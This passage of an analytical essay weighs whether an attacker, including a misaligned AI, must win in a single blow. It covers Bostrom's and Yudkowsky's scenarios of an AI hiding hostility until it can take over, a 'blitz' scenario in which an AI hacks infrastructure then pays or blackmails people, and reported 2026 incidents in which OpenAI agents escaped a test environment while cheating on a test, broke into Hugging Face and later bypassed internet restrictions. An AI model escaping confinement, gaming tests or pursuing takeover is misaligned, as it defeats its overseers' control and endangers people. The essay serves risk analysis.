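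Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron were more pessimistic in October 2025. Their essay *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, warns that AI could tip the balance completely towards attackers, who might search for new flaws during an operation instead of months beforehand. If so, the fourth premise would fail. The essay also describes a possible later stage in which organisations use AI to find and patch flaws in the software they run without waiting for its maker. That would shorten the slowest part of repair, but it raises the question of who is responsible if such a patch breaks something. Schneier, Adkins and Evron call all of this speculation.

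Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist, expects attackers to gain first and defenders later. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, he argues that AI is good at recognising patterns, which helps defenders detect intruders, but poor at the creativity and deception that the most ambitious attacks require. Attackers can exploit the years before many organisations adopt AI defences. He thinks large organisations will then be harder to attack than they are now.

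Maschmeyer's main example is an incident from July 2026, in which an OpenAI model found a zero-day in its test environment, escaped and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The model took 17,600 actions in four days, and Hugging Face detected it with the help of its own AI agents. Maschmeyer treats this as evidence that AI attackers are fast but noisy. But the model still got in, and it was trying to cheat on a test, so an intelligence service's system might hide more carefully. The incident also showed that safeguards against misuse can hinder defenders. They blocked Hugging Face when it tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, and it had to use Chinese models instead.

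Maschmeyer also warns that if defensive AI learns an attacker's methods from each operation and blocks them in the next, the attacker may put everything into one massive attack while the methods still work. In the stock model, this is most likely when lifetimes fall faster than discovery rises, because the attacker's reserves shrink. When discovery rises faster, the attacker can tolerate being caught more often.

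### New pathogens and new messages

An attacker can test an exploit on a private copy of the target's software within seconds and send it anywhere at once. Replacing a biological weapon would take much longer. AI may speed up the generation of ideas, but laboratory work is still limited by how fast organisms grow, and no laboratory can show how a disease would spread through a real city. Even the large Soviet programme had no genetically modified strains in its stockpile by 1990. Generating ideas faster would not have removed the need to test, produce and deliver the weapons.

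Countermeasures to pathogens are also slow to develop, so slow replacement alone does not make the single-blow argument right about pathogens. A state that developed one new agent every two years, each without a good countermeasure for two years, would have on average one agent that lacked a good countermeasure. That is a tiny stock by software standards, but a pathogen that spreads from person to person can infect many people without a new attack on each.

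Persuasion is closer to software, and in some ways faster. An AI can write a new message in seconds, try versions of it on thousands of people in a day and deliver the best one immediately. If a fact-checker exposes one false claim, the campaign can replace it the same afternoon. Learning whether a message has a lasting effect is much harder. Hackenburg and colleagues had to wait five to ten months to find that most of their AI's influence had faded. A campaign also needs people to pay attention and trust the source, and an account that loses its followers' trust may need months to build a new audience.

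## Must an attacker with one narrow advantage win in a single blow?

The first four premises of the single-blow argument are that the capability works only while defenders are ignorant of it, that using it reveals it, that countermeasures arrive before the attacker has won, and that the attacker can't replace the lost capability in time. Read literally, these premises mean that the attacker loses if all four hold. The attacker can avoid this only by winning before the countermeasures arrive, which would make the third premise false. The fifth step, that the attacker must win in one blow, describes this exception.

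"One blow" here means all the attacks made before defenders respond, however many there are. An attacker who breaks into 500 companies in the hour before anyone responds has struck one blow. The blow can last a year if countermeasures take that long.

The step also assumes that partial gains don't count. A thief who has emptied half a vault when the police arrive may get away with that half and come back for the rest by another method. It also assumes that the attacker has no other strength, but an army that opens a gap with a secret weapon can send ordinary soldiers through it.

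### Why an AI might hide until it can win

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his scenario, which an online reading group summarised in *Superintelligence 8*, an AI tries to take power in phases. It may first acquire any major skills it lacks. It then prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and finally acts openly, perhaps killing people at the start to remove opposition.

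This attacker strikes suddenly, but by then its advantage is no longer narrow. Bostrom thinks that strengths in a few narrow areas could be enough for a patient agent with no opponents to take over much of the accessible universe, but such an agent doesn't have to worry about countermeasures.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, holds that a capable AI would not reveal its hostility before it could win, because people who noticed earlier could still switch it off. This risk differs from burn-on-use because it comes from exposing the attacker rather than the method. An intelligence service that loses an exploit can try something else later, but an AI caught by its developers may lose everything, including capabilities it never used. Such an AI has a stronger reason to rely on a single blow than burn-on-use alone would give it, unless it can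 attack without being traced.

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025) suggests several reasons why an AI might still attack too early. If it expects its developers to shut it down anyway, a small chance of success may look better than none. It may also have a goal short of world domination, or misjudge its own strength. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was only trying to cheat on a test, so its behaviour is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's claim, which concerns an AI that aims to win and can plan for it.

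### How large a lead, and in what?

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if many projects were advancing together. He thought a country 30 years ahead of all others during the Industrial Revolution could probably have conquered them. If AI speeds up progress by a factor of 10 to 100, he reasoned, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough.

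In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a rival discovers 10 useful ideas a year and the leader is 30 ideas ahead, a three-year lead. Then everyone works ten times as fast. If most new ideas are public, the gap may stay at about 30, and the rival can now close it in less than four months. By Kokotajlo's own reasoning, the leader would need three years.

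Kokotajlo still thinks a company could get far enough ahead if it did about 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start, but that lead would be in technology generally. A commenter on his review distinguished a "broad" advantage across many capabilities from a "tall" one in a single important capability. The single-blow argument is about tall advantages, and Kokotajlo's historical comparison offers little evidence about those.

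In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems with only human-like skills and no technological lead would be "a civilization-level problem" if they set out to disempower humanity and were roughly as numerous as people. A population that large could lose some battles and continue with other methods, so it would not have to depend on one secret capability. But it would first have to grow that large without anyone stopping it.

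### The single domain theorem

Barten and Martin come closest to claiming that one narrow advantage is enough. They start from the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which several imperfect defences work together because one layer covers the holes in another. Under their "single domain theorem", the entire defence fails if attackers can win in just one domain and winning there is sufficient for a takeover. Defenders therefore have to hold every such domain. If there were five, and defenders had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding each, they would have only a 59 per cent chance of holding them all.

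The theorem's logic is hard to dispute, because the conclusion follows from the word "sufficient". The disagreement is over whether any domain is sufficient. Barten and Martin describe a hypothetical AI that escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to fire it again unless people obey.

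This AI needs to be good at computer security, persuasion and coercion, so its advantage is not confined to one domain. Defenders could also interrupt it at any stage. If it had an even chance at each step of escaping, persuading someone, firing the weapon and making people obey, its chance of managing all four would be about 6 per cent. The threat to fire again works only because people know about the weapon, so the example doesn't depend on winning in a single blow.

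*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists "Attackers Only Need One Success" as an advantage for attackers and "Attackers must penetrate all defenses" as an advantage for defenders. Both can be true because they refer to different successes. One unpatched computer may be enough to get into a company, but an attacker who wants to shut down its factory has to get past every defense between that computer and the factory's machines.

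Smeets cites the strategist Colin Gray, who pointed out that armies, navies and air forces usually do not decide a war on their own. Smeets thinks that deciding a war alone is too strict a test of whether a cyber capability is worth having. It is the right test for the theorem, though, because a domain that only helps the attacker is not enough for a takeover.

Barten and Martin suggest that an extremely deadly biological weapon might pass. They rate biology as strongly offense-dominant and computer security as moderately so, and are unsure about persuasion, but they call these ratings speculative. The ratings cover how hard each domain is to defend, not whether winning there would let an attacker take over.

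### A campaign with ten capabilities

Partial gains can add up if the defenders win back less between attacks than the attacker gains from each one. Suppose that victory requires 100 points, that each capability gains the attacker 15 points before the defenders close it, and that the defenders win back 5 points before the next attack. The attacker reaches 15 points, falls back to 10 and rises to 25. It has 95 points after nine uses and 105 after ten, so it needs ten capabilities to win.

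If each use gains *g* points and the defenders recover *r* points between uses, the attacker's position after *n* uses is:

ng − (n − 1)r

The table keeps the gain at 15 and varies the recovery.

| Points recovered between uses | Capabilities needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 18 |
| 12 | 30 |
| 14 | 86 |
| 15 | No number is enough |

When defenders recover everything they lost, the attacker starts from zero each time and can win only with a capability that gains all 100 points in one use. An attacker with one 15-point capability loses in every row, but an attacker with ten such capabilities can win by using them one after another if the defenders recover slowly enough.

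Because defenders recover between attacks, an attacker with several capabilities also has a reason to use them together. Seven used at once gain 105 points, while spreading them out would require three more. A reserve of capabilities can therefore make one massive attack more attractive, provided that they don't all do the same damage.

The example leaves out damage to the defenders' ability to respond. If each attack also reduced the next recovery by one point, the attacker would need eight capabilities instead of ten. The example also leaves out what defenders learn. If each capability gained the attacker a tenth less than the previous one, the attacker would peak at about 53 points after 11 uses and then decline, however many capabilities it had left.

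Its most serious omission is probably that defenders may find the attacker. If each use had a 20 per cent chance of leading them to the attacker and ending the campaign, the attacker would have only a 13 per cent chance of reaching a tenth use. A state can often survive being identified, because other states hesitate to go to war over a computer attack. A criminal gang or an AI that its developers can switch off has more reason to finish early.

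### Four ways to avoid a single blow

An attacker who uses a capability without anyone noticing can use it again, contrary to the second premise. In *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes*, Harknett and Smeets discuss Operation Shady RAT, a series of break-ins at more than 70 governments and organisations that lasted several years before a security researcher described them in 2011. Other researchers have often attributed the break-ins to a unit of the Chinese army.

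Spying can go unnoticed for years, but an attacker who takes over a government or cuts off a country's electricity should expect the victims to notice. An attacker can therefore use a capability secretly to prepare a bid for control more easily than to complete one. The Allies secretly read German messages for much of the Second World War, but they still needed armies to defeat Germany.

The fourth premise, that the attacker cannot replace a lost capability in time, is false if the attacker has a large reserve of different attacks. Harknett and Smeets cite the security company FireEye, which concluded that a "Digital Quartermaster" had been supplying several Chinese hacking groups with malicious software and servers since at least 2013. A group with such a supplier can lose one tool and carry on, though for how long depends on how fast the supplier replaces the tools that defenders block.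 Sharing a supplier is also a risk, because defenders who learn to recognise its products in one campaign may recognise them in the others.

An attacker can also first disable the defender's response, so countermeasures do not arrive in time and the third premise fails. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft bombed a nuclear reactor in Syria. According to Smeets, Israel allegedly fed Syria's air defences a false picture of the sky, which let ordinary F-15 and F-16 fighters complete the raid unnoticed. NDU Press (2021), the American National Defense University's publisher, writes more generally that a temporary advantage in one domain may allow a much more powerful attack from another.

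But the attacker then needs strength in both domains. Without bombers, Israel would have gained nothing by keeping Syria from seeing its airspace for a few hours. Smeets notes that the method is also risky, because the second part may end in disaster if the first fails. And Israel only wanted to destroy a single site and leave, whereas an attacker seeking world domination would have to disable every means of serious response and keep them all disabled.

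The fourth way is to accumulate power so slowly, or so lawfully, that nobody treats it as an attack. This also contradicts the third premise, since defenders may know what is happening and still not respond. Kokotajlo imagines a company, already controlled by its own AI, that takes over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" instead of fighting it. Barten and Martin observe that if an AI could take over without breaking any law, nobody could lawfully stop it. No company has done anything on this scale, so the best real evidence about slow accumulation comes from espionage.

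### Can small gains add up to domination?

Harknett and Smeets argue that scholars have paid too much attention to whether a single surprise computer attack could cripple a country. They think states can gain more from *campaigns*, series of coordinated operations whose effects add up over time. They contrast this "slow-bleed" strategy with a "quick-stab" one. A slow loss is harder to notice, the law on such operations is unsettled, and no single theft is serious enough to provoke a war.

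Harknett and Smeets use China as their main example. In 2014 Chinese hackers stole almost 22 million records on current and former government employees from the American government's personnel office, including 5.6 million people's fingerprints. An intelligence service could combine these with medical, airline and hotel records from other thefts to track American officials and perhaps identify the people they met. Harknett and Smeets think analysts who treat each theft as a separate incident miss the value of the combined data.

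Burn-on-use is weak here because the stolen information stays useful after the victim discovers the theft. Even if the organisation closes the flaw that let the hackers in, its employees can't change their fingerprints or dates of birth.

It is less clear how much power such campaigns bring. The political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts that China's bureaucracy and industry can make good use of everything its hackers collect. Andrea and Mauro Gilli studied China's efforts to copy American stealth fighters and found that China had gained relatively little from an enormous amount of stolen data. Harknett and Smeets reply that China did gain something, including a fighter that radar detects from the front only at shorter range. The theft also forced the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, to rewrite software and redesign antennas.

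They also quote the analyst Robert Farley, who put China about 20 years behind the United States in stealth technology but ahead of every other country. Farley attributes this to legal purchases and heavy state investment as well as theft, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from hacking.

Even if Harknett and Smeets are right, their conclusion falls far short of showing that an attacker could achieve domination. They define strategic advantage as any shift in the distribution of power towards the attacker. China could achieve that every year and still be far from ruling the world, especially if its rivals were developing new aircraft while it copied their old ones. In the campaign example, this would mean that the attacker makes small gains while its rivals recover considerably.

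Slow accumulation probably also becomes harder as it succeeds. The American government began to publicly acknowledge systematic Chinese theft in 2006, after hackers had taken up to 20 terabytes of data from a defence network. It didn't go to war over the theft, but it would have far more reason to fight a rival that was about to gain control of its armed forces. An attacker may therefore accumulate power quietly for years and still need a sudden move at the end. Barten and Martin describe such a scenario, in which an AI makes itself useful to the economy and the military and gains control of factories before it strikes.

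### Striking once and finishing at once

An attacker who can surprise an enemy only once doesn't necessarily have to win the war with that surprise. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital the next year, and he lost many of his men. But his steel weapons and horses were still effective after the Aztecs had seen them, and he returned and captured the city in 1521.

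In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion hosted by Katja Grace (2014), one participant offered the Spanish conquests as an example of a decisive strategic advantage. Others objected that the Spaniards had many local allies and that European diseases had weakened their enemies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find human allies too. The objections still make the conquests poor evidence that a lead in weapons is enough to win, but the fighting in Mexico shows that a small force can survive a serious defeat and go on to win.

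The early American monopoly on nuclear weapons raises the opposite possibility, that a devastating first blow might not have been enough. Some participants in Grace's discussion thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and then building more. One replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. No one can settle this, but the bombs' power didn't depend on secrecy, so the United States could have kept attacking as its factories made more.

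The United States never tried, although some senior officers were in favour. Pimpale recounts in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that President Eisenhower was appalled by the number of deaths such a war would cause. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom doubts that an AI would be held back by the things that restrain people, such as reluctance to risk everything on a fifty-fifty bet.

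An attacker also has to deal with whoever survives the first blow. If the victim has nuclear weapons, Pimpale argues, the attacker must destroy them, make sure nobody is willing or able to order their use, or be able to bear the retaliation. It must then stop all its rivals from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own. A blow that lasts an hour can't do that by itself, because the attacker has to watch its rivals and be able to enforce its demands for years.

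A secret capability is hard to threaten with, so an attacker with nothing else must, as Pimpale notes, actually use it. The attacker then needs another way to control the survivors.

Barten and Martin describe how an AI might try to bridge this gap. In their "blitz" scenario, an AI that is superhuman at hacking but unexceptional at strategy attacks power, finance and communications. It hopes to cause enough chaos to survive, then pays or blackmails people to build robots and do other tasks. The opening attack depends on surprise, but by the later stages everyone knows there is an attacker. People can refuse to work for it, cut off its money and disconnect the computers it runs on. They would probably do this badly at first, but the AI would have to keep beating them long after it had lost its original advantage.

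## Why can a single decisive attack not be rehearsed, and what does that do to its odds?

The last two steps of the single-blow argument are that the blow cannot be rehearsed and that the attempt is therefore riskier than the attacker's capability suggests. A full rehearsal against the real defender would already be an attack. An AI that opened with a computer attack and then tried to bribe or blackmail people into working for it would need every stage to succeed, without ever having seen the whole plan work.

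Attackers can still practise parts of an attack, and the table shows what they can learn from doing so.

| Kind of practice | What the attacker can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation or computer simulation | Whether the plan hangs together, and which steps matter most | Whether its assumptions are true |
| A replica of the target | Whether the method works on the machines | What the people around the machines will do |
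| A small attack on somebody else | How some real defenders react | Whether the intended target will react the same way, or has learned from the trial |
| A hidden trial on the real target | How machines and staff behave while nobody suspects an attack | What the staff will do once they know |

In Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets says that some units in NATO countries have never carried out a disruptive operation and can train only on imitation networks, which always have limitations. Russian units have practised on real Ukrainian networks for years, which Smeets considers valuable experience, but they failed when they tried to cut off part of Ukraine's electricity after the 2022 invasion. Ukraine's defenders had presumably learned from the earlier attacks too.

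An attack is much harder when it has to happen at a precise time. Smeets contrasts stealing a handbag from any parked car on a dark street with stealing one from a particular moving car at two in the afternoon. A single attack on many targets is closer to the second theft, because everything has to work at the same moment.

### Stuxnet

The best-known rehearsed attack is Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges enriched uranium by spinning at very high speed. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had made the worm, though neither government has officially confirmed this.

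Sanger says in GBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012) that the two countries first used a separate program to map the plant's electronics. American officials then built a full-scale replica at government laboratories and attacked it. In one test, computer commands alone reduced a centrifuge to rubble. According to Smeets, the replica used centrifuges from Muammar Gaddafi's Libya.

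The attackers kept learning inside the real plant. Officials regularly told President Obama what the latest version of the worm had or had not done, and he authorised the next step. Axelrod and Iliev report that Stuxnet went undetected for 17 months. Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway, so managers blamed their own staff and fired some of them. This is an exception to the sixth step of the argument, since an attacker can practise on the real target for as long as the damage looks like bad luck. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* suggests that the worm's makers came to see the campaign as a field experiment with a new kind of weapon, which may explain why they grew less careful about secrecy.

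In Sanger's account, the worm then escaped onto an engineer's computer when he connected it to a centrifuge, and it began spreading around the world when he later went online. A test on the replica could have exposed this mistake only if somebody had thought to include such an engineer. A Belarusian antivirus company detected the worm on 17 June 2010 (Maschmeyer, *The Subversive Trilemma*, 2021).

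How much damage Stuxnet did is harder to establish. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than they expected from ordinary breakdowns, and suggested the worm as a possible cause. Sanger dates the worm's escape to the end of 2010 and puts the loss of 1,000 centrifuges after it, which conflicts with both their dates and the worm's discovery in June 2010.

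Axelrod and Iliev put the number of centrifuges at 5,000, while Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) gives 9,000. The lower figure probably counts centrifuges in operation and the higher one those installed. The Institute for Science and International Security (2011) reports that the number enriching uranium fell below 4,000 but had reached about 6,000 by late 2010 or early 2011, although some of those may have been idle.

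Axelrod and Iliev estimate that Stuxnet delayed Iran by about six months. Sanger cites an official estimate of 18 months to two years, but says some outside experts think Iran recovered fairly quickly. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and thinks the attack may even have helped Iran. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, she says the attack led Iran to guard its plants better while the rest of the world wrongly believed the programme had suffered a major setback.

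The Cato Institute, an American think tank, points out that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. So Stuxnet did not stop the programme, but these figures don't show how much more uranium Iran would have produced without it.

Stuxnet would have failed if it had needed to end Iran's nuclear programme in one blow, even though its makers had tested it on real centrifuges and watched it work inside the plant. The six-month delay it caused may still have been worth the effort to governments that wanted time for diplomacy. But the attack also made it harder to surprise Iran the same way again. Smeets expects that the next time Iranian centrifuges break in large numbers, engineers will immediately suspect a computer attack.

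### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer thinks these difficulties are typical of covert operations. He compares computer attacks with older methods such as placing a spy in a factory, because both secretly turn the victim's own systems against it. The attacker has to find a weakness in a system somebody else designed, exploit it unnoticed, gain control and keep it until the operation has achieved its goal. An operation usually fails if it is discovered, because the victim can arrest the spy or delete the program.

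Maschmeyer argues that such operations involve a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon an operation produces its effects. Intensity depends on how badly each target suffers and how many targets there are. Control covers both the attacker's hold on the victim's system and the effects of using it.

An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. Breaking into more machines gives more people a chance to notice. An attacker who wants to be sure of the result has to prepare for longer and limit the number of targets. Maschmeyer calls this a trilemma and concludes that an operation can maximise at most two of speed, number of targets and certainty of the result.

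A decisive attack has to be intense, and it also has to be fast if the attacker must win before countermeasures arrive. By Maschmeyer's reasoning, the attacker would then have little control, even though an attacker who can't try again needs it most. Attackers can badly misjudge a program's effects. Maschmeyer says the Morris worm of 1988 was supposed to map the network harmlessly, but it caused huge disruption. NotPetya, which the American and British governments blame on the Russian military, also hit Russian organisations, according to Smeets.

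AI may make an attack even harder to control. Maschmeyer warns in his article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative that a model told to break into one network might attack a different company or invent the data it was supposed to steal.

Maschmeyer tested his theory on five disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, and found that they supported it. That is a small sample, and it can't include operations that nobody discovered. According to War on the Rocks, American cyber forces are slow because their organisation is built around an intelligence agency's patience, not because of their technology. If that is right, reorganising them could make them faster without an equal loss of control.

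Jason Healey (2022) also objected that Maschmeyer overlooks several important factors in his low opinion of such operations. In his reply, Maschmeyer (2022) accepted that they can serve many purposes, but argued that they tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. World domination would be an extreme case of such a goal. However, the trade-off applies at a given level of skill, and a very capable AI might be both faster than a human team and better at keeping control.

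### Five steps that must all succeed

An attacker whose plan has five necessary steps faces the same odds as defenders who have to hold five domains. If each step has an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the whole plan has a 59 per cent chance.

The calculation changes if the attacker is unsure of its own skill. Suppose it is equally likely to be 99 per cent reliable at every step or only 70 per cent reliable at every step. Its average reliability is 84.5 per cent, and multiplying that figure by itself five times over gives a 43 per cent chance of success. But the attacker's true chance is either 95 per cent or 17 per cent, and the average of those is 56 per cent:

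½ × 0.99⁵ + ½ × 0.70⁵ = 0.56, whereas 0.845⁵ = 0.43

Multiplying the average chances of success at each step overstates the risk of failure, because the same skill affects every step. An attacker that gets through the first step is more likely to be skilled, and so more likely to get through the others. The common argument that an elaborate plan will fail because many probabilities multiply to a small number is weaker when the steps depend on one another in this way.

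The attacker still doesn't know whether its chance of success is 95 or 17 per cent. The table shows how much it could learn from rehearsals that reproduced every step of the real attack.

| Rehearsals, all successful | Chance that the attacker is the skilled kind | Chance that the real attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 56% |
| One | 85% | 83% |
| Two | 97% | 93% |

A replica provides this kind of evidence only about the steps it includes. If long practice has made each of four steps 99 per cent reliable, but the fifth depends on the defenders' reaction and has a 50 per cent chance of working, the plan has a 48 per cent chance of success. More practice on the first four steps can't raise that above 50 per cent.

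An attacker that values its ordinary life at 0.7, on a scale where a failed attack is 0 and a successful one is 1, should not attack with a 56 per cent chance of success. If it could find out how skilled it was, it would attack only if it was skilled, and its expected outcome would be 0.83 instead of 0.7. Being unable to rehearse therefore deters this attacker and leaves it worse off.

If waiting is worth less than 0.17 to the attacker, it does better to attack whether or not it is skilled. This may be the case for an AI that expects its developers to shut it down. A rehearsal might improve its plan but would not change its decision. So even if the seventh step of the argument is true and the attempt is riskier than it looks, the attacker may not be deterred.

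### A first strike that has to be almost perfect

A state that attacks a nuclear power has a great deal to lose unless its first strike prevents retaliation. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed whether AI could make such a strike possible. They pointed out that nobody can test the strike in advance, and that the same is true of a cyberattack on the networks that carry the order to retaliate. If an AI system reported the position of every Chinese nuclear weapon, an American president who attacked would be risking the country on the report being right.

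The attacker would need to be nearly certain of success, because one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. If a rival had ten submarines at sea and the attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one survived. Ordinary testing can hardly establish the reliability this attack requires. To be 95 per cent confident that a method fails less than once in a hundred uses, the attacker would need about 300 trials without a failure.

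The rival would also be changing its defences in the meantime. It could use underwater speakers to play recordings of submarines, build decoy missile launchers or drive the real ones faster. Many of these measures are simple, and each could make earlier tests less relevant. Lalwani argues that an attacker could not be certain it had found every weapon unless it was certain it had seen through every countermeasure.

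AI might narrow this gap with better simulations. It could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors and test a plan against many possible responses. Winter-Levy accepts that AI might also invent methods nobody has thought of, and that very fast progress could leave rivals temporarily vulnerable. They might not notice the danger if the attacker was only getting better at analysing data it already collected. But he expects the physics of the ocean to remain an obstacle, and thinks governments would need time to test new systems and reorganise around them. Even with better simulations, the attacker would still have to guess which response a frightened government will choose.

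Winter-Levy and Lalwani make a good case that a cautious government would not risk an untested strike. Their argument is less reassuring about an attacker that doesn't fear retaliation. An AI might not care if cities were destroyed in response, though it would probably still need some of their power stations and computers.

### Failed attacks as warnings

In Axelrod and Iliev's model of timing, the owner of a secret capability uses it early because the stakes are high. An attacker may also act early by mistake. Some writers on AI risk therefore expect failed attacks, which they call warning shots, before any attack that could succeed.

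Suppose 1,000 AI systems secretly plan to take over, and each needs ten years to prepare. Their estimates of that time are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years. If each attacks when it thinks it is ready, the most overconfident system will attack first, after about three and a half years. With ten systems, the first attack comes after about seven years, and with three, after a little more than eight.

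This calculation assumes that the systems make independent mistakes. A thousand copies of one model might all make the same estimate and provide no early warning. A sudden jump in capability could also produce a system able to win before any weaker one had tried. A very clumsy failure might reassure people when it should worry them.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the closest real example, although the OpenAI agents behind it were not trying to take power. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Maschmeyer writes that Hugging Face noticed the noisy agents "almost instantly". That is hard to reconcile with an attack that lasted four days, unless the agents carried on after being noticed.

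OpenAI took longer to recognise what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It then tried to contain them. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

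Despite these measures, an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access in September, and OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The earlier failed attack had prompted countermeasures, consistent with the warning-shot argument, but they were still incomplete two months later.

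### One critical try for people too

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to the defenders, arguing that humanity has only one critical try at making a very powerful AI safe, because if the first system able to kill everyone wants to do so, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Developers can test weaker systems, and they can test a powerful one in confinement. But if a capable AI would hide its hostility until it could win, as Yudkowsky expects, these tests would miss it because, like the replica of Natanz, they reproduce the machine but not the situation that matters.

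An attacker's poor odds also protect defenders less when there are several attackers. If five unskilled attackers each have an independent 17 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 60 per cent. If defenders learn enough from each failure to halve the next attacker's chance, that figure falls to 29 per cent. Yudkowsky worries that lessons from weak systems may not apply to a much stronger one, in which case the earlier failures would do little to reduce its chance of success.
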